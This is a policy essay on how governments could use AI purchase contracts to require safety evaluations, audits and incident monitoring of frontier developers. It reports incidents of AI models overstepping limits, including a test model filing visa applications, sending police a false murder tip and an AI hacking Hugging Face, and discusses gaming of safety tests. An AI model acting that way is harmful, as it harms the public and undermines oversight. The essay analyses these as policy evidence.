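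The developer's outside option can also make refusal easier. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and expects it to need more. If a government leaves a developer that is short of computing power, the developer can sell the freed capacity to another customer, so *O* is nearly as large as *P*. Anthropic also has $131 billion on hand, so it can afford to wait while a government decides whether to leave.

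Part of the cost of a delay is business lost to competitors, because customers who can't get the new model may go to a rival. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. That is roughly the position one would expect from the arithmetic. A buyer can reduce the loss to rivals by imposing the same delay on all its suppliers, just as UNICEF required heat monitors from every bidder. But only a regulator can delay every developer, because a developer can escape a buyer's delay by giving up its government business, and then get ahead of the companies that accepted it.

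A government could also trade part of its discount for testing. If agencies used $100 million worth of ChatGPT a year at list price, a 50% discount would save them $50 million, enough to pay for ten $5 million tests. If they accepted a 45% discount instead, the $5 million difference would pay for one test a year at no extra cost to OpenAI.

### Buying on ordinary commercial terms

Even a condition that a developer would accept must comply with procurement rules. American agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, as procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The regulation for such purchases limits an agency's power to impose requirements that aren't customary in the market. Agencies also get AI as an added feature of software they already use, in which case they may have to reopen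 the whole agreement to change the AI terms.

Tillipman thinks the usual commercial methods make it hard for the government to obtain audit rights and adequate transparency, though GSA's clause shows that an agency can still add some duties for vendors. Agencies have more freedom when they negotiate a contract from scratch, but they often avoid this because it is slow. The Pentagon used "other transactions" for its 2025 AI agreements, so the limits of commercial methods didn't apply.

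The restriction on unusual requirements would matter less if private customers such as banks and hospitals began to ask developers for independent test results, because an agency could then ask for the same results as a customary term. Government and private pressure would reinforce each other, and the developer could satisfy both kinds of customer with one test.

Cheap and free AI tools can bypass purchasing checks, and a city can't attach safety conditions to tools its reviewers never see. For *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities. Purchasing rules typically let small purchases skip competitive bidding, so staff can buy low-cost AI tools with a government payment card. Vendors also add AI features to existing contracts without telling the city. Palantir donated predictive policing software to the New Orleans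 police department, and key officials and council members didn't know about it because no money had changed hands.

### Contractors, reputation and secret work

A government's influence can extend beyond its own purchases through flow-down, in which its requirements also apply to its contractors. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic required defence contractors to certify that they weren't using the company's models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon.

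The same method could support a safety standard. A government could bar contractors from using untested models in government work, and a contractor might then choose a tested model for the rest of its business to avoid running two systems. The government conceded in the Anthropic case that such a term can cover only government work, so any wider effect would depend on contractors finding it easier to use one system.

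Some of Anthropic's reported losses came from customers that the Pentagon had no power over. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble, another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half. A partner also replaced Claude in its FDA project, eliminating more than $100 million in expected sales. These amounts total about $300 million, more than the full value of the Pentagon agreement. They are Anthropic's own estimates, given to persuade a judge that it needed protection, and some of the disrupted deals may have gone ahead later.

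A poor result in a safety test would probably alarm customers less than a national security label did, but it could influence a bank or hospital that can't test a model for dangerous abilities itself. Publishing results is therefore an easy way for a government to increase *S*, provided customers trust the tests. If they suspect that officials give low scores to companies they dislike, a bad result may do little harm or even attract supporters to the company, as Anthropic's refusal did.

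Punishing a company for disagreeing may also leave the government with less information. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that contractors may be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Tillipman expects frightened companies to accept terms they should have challenged. The bigger loss for safety could be candour about the models, since a developer that fears being called a security risk has less reason to volunteer what went wrong in its own tests.

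Classified work gives a government another kind of leverage, because no private customer can offer it. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, so a developer that loses its clearance can't quickly get it back. A government could add safety tests to that vetting, when the developer already expects close examination. But slow vetting also limits how many cleared suppliers the Pentagon can turn to if one fails a test. OpenAI says its own security-cleared staff will take part in its Pentagon deployment, which should help the military use the system safely but will also make OpenAI harder to replace.

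### Buying together

A single city has little chance of changing a frontier developer's behaviour. Emily Royall led a team in San Antonio that ran nearly 30 trials of new technology over seven years, including AI cameras and chatbots for residents. Royall (2025) reports in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that some systems trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. The trials gave the city good evidence about what it was buying. But when her team put responsible-AI requirements into larger purchases, it found that the city lacked the market leverage to make the requirements work.

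Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy from one competitively awarded contract. American states and cities already buy office supplies and cloud services this way through organisations such as NASPO ValuePoint. Suppose 50 governments each spend $4 million a year with a developer, and half of that is profit. The developer would need two and a half years of profit from one government to cover a $5 million test, but only 18 days of profit from all 50. Covering a $200 million delay would take two years of profit from all 50.

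The governments would also have to agree on a test. Royall points out that AI lacks the independent laboratories and certification that governments rely on when they buy other risky goods, such as water treatment chemicals. Public benchmarks measure things like truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, but they weren't designed around a city's own tasks. In September 2025 the procurement committee of the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, was collecting information from cooperative vendors, drafting shared contract templates and looking for products members could buy together. Shared templates save each city from writing its own terms, but they add little bargaining power until the members are ready to turn down the same vendor.

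OneGov has already brought American governments together on price. State, local and tribal governments can use OpenAI's federal discount, which OpenAI says extends access to about 23 million people. Anthropic's offer is also open to them and to US territories, according to *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026). If each of those 23 million people used $100 worth of ChatGPT a year, OpenAI would receive $2.3 billion in revenue, including $350 million from federal employees. If half of the $2.3 billion were profit, losing the business would cost OpenAI $1.15 billion a year, while even four delays costing $200 million each would cost it $800 million.

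OpenAI would face that loss only if all these governments were willing to leave together. They share a discount, but each decides for itself whether to buy. Will's account of the OpenAI deal mentions training and data protection but no common safety test. The governments may also want different safeguards. A state that wanted stronger safeguards would gain little from acting with a federal department that wanted fewer, and a developer could use each customer's demands as a reason to refuse the other's.

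### Depending on a supplier

The US Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025. Ten months later, with Anthropic's $1 offer about to expire, the department planned to award the company a contract without competition so that staff could keep using the model (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). It intended to hold a broader competition afterwards (FedScoop, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). A department that needs to keep a model available to its staff can hardly threaten to drop the vendor over a missing safety report, even if it has paid almost nothing for the product so far.

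The new usage-based pricing may give agencies more leverage. An agency that pays for usage, with no minimum purchase, can move a tenth of its work to another model this month and more the next. It can therefore penalise a developer without cutting off its staff's access to the model, much as Pharmac fines a supplier without dropping its drug. Rising bills also give agencies a reason to compare models, which they lacked when the price was 47 cents. But keeping a second model approved and ready takes staff time even when nobody uses it. Usage pricing also makes costs hard to predict, since a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

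### Wanting the model first

Governments also want the newest models, as NASA and the NSA showed by deploying Mythos quickly. If a model can find weaknesses in computer networks, a government that waits to buy it may be more exposed because a rival got it sooner. A health service that waits a year for a new drug harms its own patients, but it isn't worse off because another country bought the drug first.

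A developer can put pressure on governments with stricter terms by selling first to the government with the easiest terms. If one country requires three months of testing before purchase and another requires none, officials in the first will face questions about why they are behind. They could answer part of the criticism by testing a model during limited early use or before its release. Testing before release needs the developer's cooperation, which is easier to get before a government has told its agencies they must have the model.

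### The supplier's home government

The American government can also override contracts that governments outside the United States hold with AI developers. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, foreign customers lost access to them regardless of what their contracts said about continuity of supply. Fortune (2026) reported that month that such orders could push foreign customers towards models made in their own countries. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told the magazine he expected the dispute to end within 48 hours and then recur in six weeks.

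The US government may also object to a foreign buyer's conditions, as it did to British drug prices. The buyer can partly protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can switch it off. The open model may be less capable, but if it does the essential work well enough, the buyer can refuse an American developer's terms without shutting down a public service.

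## What a purchase contract could require of a frontier AI developer

In a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that large AI developers be required to submit their models to a government safety evaluation before release. Only developers whose models pass would be eligible to sell to federal agencies. The government hasn't adopted the proposal, but it is the most detailed public version of buyer enforcement for frontier AI, and a contract could include most of it.

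### The proposal

The rule would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the previous 12 months on computing power to train frontier models, and any frontier developer earning at least $500 million a year from AI. The government would count affiliates together, so a company couldn't escape the rule by splitting itself up. The group chose to define developers rather than models because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses. The weakness of a dollar threshold is that training gets cheaper, so a company that builds an equally dangerous model for $60 million might be exempt.

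The evaluation would start with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The letter suggests adding other risks later, such as models that evade human oversight, copy themselves, manipulate people or do AI research on their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements, would develop the methods and at least advise the reviewers.

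To qualify for contracts, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release". Godoy's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* describes this as withholding contracts from companies that fail. The requirement would give the government a say over when the developer could release a model to any customer, but a developer that ignored it would lose only government business. Developers can easily afford a test, but a delayed release could cost them more than all their federal sales. A condition that covered only the government's own purchases would be much easier to enforce.

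The group evidently didn't expect contracts to be enough, since it also asked for mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act and a permanent Commerce Department office that could fine developers.

### Voluntary tests in Washington

The White House considered mandatory reviews and dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump postponed signing an order planned for 21 May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June makes the reviews voluntary. The NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners.

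The order bars its use to create a mandatory licence, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers who don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. That would be a poor, informal version of the May proposal, because developers wouldn't know how much their cooperation counts or what result they need.

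Officials finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests in August. They didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. By 10 September the White House still hadn't published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money.

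CAISI's agreements are separate from the order. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its tests are unclassified and cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the center's new name.

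In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November, the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money and influence. But banks and hospitals can't act on results that the center doesn't publish, which removes one of the main reasons for a developer to care about its score.

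To protect independence, the May letter also recommended that reviewers step aside when their part of the government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has spent most of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. Under that rule, NSA staff probably couldn't review Anthropic's models until the case ended, and someone else with the necessary skills and clearances would have to do it.

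### Three kinds of term

A contract could include evaluations, audits and monitoring without waiting for a new law. One possible set of terms is:

| | Evaluation | Audit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contract specifies | The exact version, the risks and the pass mark | The safety procedures and records to examine | Which incidents and changes to report, and how soon |
| Who checks | CAISI or an approved laboratory | An outside auditor chosen by the buyer | Agency staff, sharing reports across government |
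| Access needed | The model with and without its safeguards | Internal test results, security records and staff | Usage records, and new versions before the switch |
| Result of a breach | No purchase, or the agency keeps the old version | No new orders until the company fixes the problem | Lower payments, then suspension |
| Closest health practice | The failure limit for hip implants | WHO's factory inspections | Implant registries and WHO's reporting rules |

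**Evaluations.** A pass mark is harder to set for an AI model than for a hip implant, because a dangerous capability may be the reason an agency buys the model. An agency that defends computer networks, for example, wants a model that is good at finding their weaknesses. A better rule than failing such a model would be to require stronger safeguards the more dangerous it is. The laboratory would first measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The more dangerous the result, the larger the share of harmful requests the finished product would have to refuse.

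The first of those tests is the sensitive one, because a leaked copy of an unrestricted model could do the harm the test is meant to prevent. The laboratory therefore needs strong security, which few city governments or private consultancies could offer.

**Audits.** On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

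A purchase contract could enforce an audit requirement by obliging the developer to give the agency the auditor's report, and failing to do so would be a breach. Lying would have worse consequences, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid is liable for up to three times the loss. The Act applies only if the lie matters to the decision to pay, so the contract should make payment depend on the audit, and the agency would need to show that it does withhold money over bad audits.

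The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, who may be lenient because the company can replace them. WHO partly avoids this problem by choosing the inspectors for vaccine factories itself.

An audit can also find problems that no test of the product would reveal, as WHO's inspectors did at Panacea's factory in India. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the company's AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor who read the internal emails and asked what testing had followed might have caught the problem, which a customer could not have found by testing ChatGPT.

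**Monitoring.** Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately, but didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

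A contract could fill that gap by setting a deadline for reporting incidents and a financial penalty for missing it. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so at least eight days passed before the State Department heard about its visa forms. If the contract allowed 72 hours from discovery and took 1% off the month's bill for each further day, a company would have a reason to notify the buyer before finishing its investigation.

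Reports are also more useful when agencies pool them. A visa office that receives odd applications and a police force that receives a false tip have no reason to connect the two. Surgeons had the same difficulty with failing hip replacements until a national registry combined their cases.

### An update that weakens a safeguard

Consider an agency that pays $20 million a year for an AI coding assistant. All the figures here are invented, and the contract says:

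- An outside laboratory tests each version with 1,000 requests for help with serious hacking. The model must refuse at least 95%.
- It also tests 500 legitimate requests from security staff. The model may refuse no more than 3%.
- The laboratory gets each new version 14 days before the agency switches to it, and the developer keeps the old version running for six months.
- If a version fails, the agency stays on the old one and pays 10% less. After two months it may take its work elsewhere.

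The version the agency bought refused 970 of the hacking requests. The developer then trains an update to finish long tasks without stopping to ask questions, and the update refuses only 910. The update fails the test, and the agency keeps the old version.

A refusal rate of 91% on 100 requests would prove little, because a model that refuses 95% in the long run would score 91% or lower about 6% of the time. With 1,000 requests, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The laboratory has to keep the requests secret, or the developer could train the model to refuse only those.

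The developer's quickest fix is a filter that blocks any request mentioning an attack. The model now refuses 965 hacking requests, but it also refuses 45 of the 500 legitimate ones (9%), so it fails the second test. Without that test, the agency would have ended up with a product that looked safer but that its own security staff couldn't use.

A proper fix costs $2 million. If the price cut were the only penalty, the developer would lose about $167,000 a month and take a year to lose $2 million. It would probably have released another model by then, so waiting would be cheaper than fixing the problem. The agency's right to leave makes waiting more expensive. If half of the agency's normal payments are profit, the developer loses $333,000 over the first two months and $833,000 a month once the agency has left, so its losses reach $2 million after four months in total. This works only if the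 agency has another supplier to switch to, which a contract can't provide.

The developer might instead call the update minor and install it without telling anyone. To catch this, the laboratory would need to run some of its requests through an ordinary staff account every month, without warning the developer. A developer that hid a failing update should face a heavier penalty than one that reported it, because otherwise it would risk nothing extra by hiding the update.

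These terms would protect the agency, but they wouldn't stop the developer from selling the weaker version to everyone else. If the laboratory published its results, other customers could decide for themselves whether to buy it.

### AI note-taking in the NHS

NHS England already sets conditions for AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, in guidance published in April 2025. The supplier must work out how its tool could harm patients, put a clinician in charge of its safety, and meet national standards for data protection and cyber security. The hospital or GP practice must also carry out a safety assessment. NHS England considers a tool likely to be a medical device if it uses generative AI to summarise the consultation rather than just transcribe it. Suppliers must register medical devices with the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator.

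The supplier must also revisit its safety assessment when it changes the product. Many of these tools run on a language model from another company, so a new model from a frontier developer could create work for a small British supplier. The developer may have no contract with the NHS and no duty to explain what it changed.

NHS England had trouble getting people to follow its rules. In June 2025 it warned that tools that didn't meet its standards were in wide use, and that the organisations using them could be liable if something went wrong. Doctors could sign up for a cheap tool without asking anyone in purchasing. The checks are also fairly light, because makers of the lowest-risk medical devices declare their own compliance. NHS England later opened a national registry of note-taking suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves for that too.

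### Buyers who can't judge the answers

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks problems like this are inherent in the idea. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) he calls the use of purchasing to regulate AI a "regulatory hallucination". He argues that governments are giving public buyers a regulator's job without a regulator's skills or independence. A buyer who can't write technical requirements will borrow the industry's standards, so vendors end up setting their own rules. Buyers also want the product, which makes them reluctant to find fault with it.

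A study of what vendors tell American local governments provides good evidence for his view. The GovAI Coalition, the group of public agencies that shares contract templates, has a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions for vendors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Vendors described the purpose of their products quite well. But 22 of the 39 forms contained almost no useful information about training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

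The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without saying what the test was. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products. Several vendors answered the question about performance with figures for time saved.

Some vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to advertise. This isn't surprising, since the coalition publishes the forms, and rivals and lawyers would read any frank answer about a product's failures. The coalition mostly checks that forms are complete, not that they are accurate. Some buyers weren't looking for technical detail. One official said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how a product would solve the problem.

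None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 staff. A frontier developer has far more people who could run and document evaluations, but it has the same reasons to be vague in public and more to lose. Kuehnert and colleagues would keep the form. They found that it helps to start a conversation, and that vendors say more once they trust an agency. They think buyers should add other checks, such as outside evaluations.

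Sanchez-Graells's argument is strongest against leaving each buyer to cope alone. He would give the job to an independent authority, and the health systems that succeeded did something similar. NHS hospitals, for example, can rely on the panel that rates hip implants. His other point is harder to answer, because most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers or used to. The May letter approves of relying on experts from leading firms, but also asks the government to include academics and independent organisations. Surgeons who design implants also sit on the hip panel, but it publishes its limits, so outsiders can check its ratings in a way they can't check classified tests.

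### Paying for the tests

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has agreements with five developers. If each released four important models a year, the center's whole budget would come to $500,000 per model. IFP, a think tank, estimates that even a limited version of the center needs $26 million a year. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the center, planned to raise its funding to $28 million in fiscal 2027, but the allocation was still $10 million in November. A House committee has advanced a bill that would give the center a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

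Charging developers a fee, as WHO charges vaccine makers, would easily fix the center's budget shortage. At $1 million a model, those 20 releases would bring in $20 million, and the fee would be a very small expense for a frontier developer. The center would have to keep the fee whatever the result. The fee would not solve the center's more serious problem, which is its exposure to a White House that dislikes its findings.

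### No licence to build on

NICE can rely on a medicines regulator to assess whether a drug is safe, but an American agency buying a frontier model must assess the model's safety itself. A developer that fails the agency's assessment can still sell to everyone else.

Health buyers have set safety standards where regulation was weak, as with vaccines and hip implants. But they controlled most of the market the sellers wanted, whereas the US government does not control most of the market for frontier AI.

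European buyers are in a better position because, as Levi and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with significant penalties. A European ministry could ask for safety documents that the developer already has to prepare, which adds almost no burden. It could then use its bargaining power to seek something the law doesn't require, such as early access to new versions.

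### Models the government doesn't buy

The version sold to a government may differ from the public one. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than other customers, and a developer could also give an agency a carefully tested version while the public used a newer one. The public could then learn little about its own version from the agency version's good test results, and might be misled if the developer advertised them.

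A laboratory could run the same requests through the government's version and the public one, since it can buy the public version itself. The contract could also bar the developer from citing the government's result for any version the laboratory hadn't tested. A developer should accept these modest terms. Requiring the developer to bring the public version up to the government's standard would be much more ambitious, and legally doubtful.

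Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for a buyer to check. The model that applied for visas was still in testing, so an agency would have learned nothing about it by checking the Claude model it had bought. An internal model can also be more capable than any model on sale and may have fewer safeguards.

An audit could cover some of this. An agency has a fair reason to ask how a company supervises its internal models if those models write code for the product the agency uses or can reach the servers that hold the agency's data. It has a weaker case for asking about a research model with no connection to its purchase. The May letter proposed reporting incidents whether or not the company has released the model, and using the Defense Production Act to make developers report on hacking and weapons risks. A legal duty fits internal models better than a contract does, because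 a developer can't avoid it by turning down the sale.

### What the law allows

EU law draws a similar line. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, the conditions in a contract must be linked to what the government is buying. They can cover how the seller makes the product, even if this doesn't change the product itself, but not the seller's general corporate policy. In a 2012 case about a Dutch province buying coffee machines and supplies, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the province could favour fair-trade coffee, but ruled against its demand that bidders practise socially responsible business in general.

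An evaluation of the model being sold clearly meets this test, and so does a duty to report changes to it. An audit of how the developer trained and secured that model should also be acceptable, since it concerns how the product was made. A requirement that the developer follow a safety policy for every model it builds looks more like the demand the Dutch province lost on.

American law has no single rule of this kind, but two limits have a similar effect. The first restricts adding terms that aren't customary in commercial purchases. Officials have been able to get a waiver, and what counts as customary can change. A developer that signed September's accord would find it awkward to argue that outside audits are an unusual demand.

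The other limit is on the president's own power. In September 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors, which employ about a fifth of the American workforce, to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. He relied on a 1949 law that lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days. Several courts blocked the order, and three federal appeals courts upheld decisions against it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant a purchasing law to give presidents power over the medical decisions of millions of people. A fourth appeals court sided with Biden. He withdrew the order in May 2023, before the Supreme Court had settled the disagreement.

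The rulings are less of a threat to an AI safety test than they may seem. Checking that a product works safely before paying for it is ordinary purchasing, and it concerns the product rather than the private lives of the seller's staff. The legal risk grows as the condition reaches beyond the product being bought. If a president barred agencies from buying a chatbot because its maker had an untested model in a research lab, the company could make the same argument as the states that fought the vaccine order, that the government was using its purchases to regulate something Congress had never asked it to regulate. The "greenlight for release" in the May proposal is open to the same argument because it would govern sales to private customers. Congress could remove most of the doubt by writing the condition into a statute, as it did for government cars in 1964.
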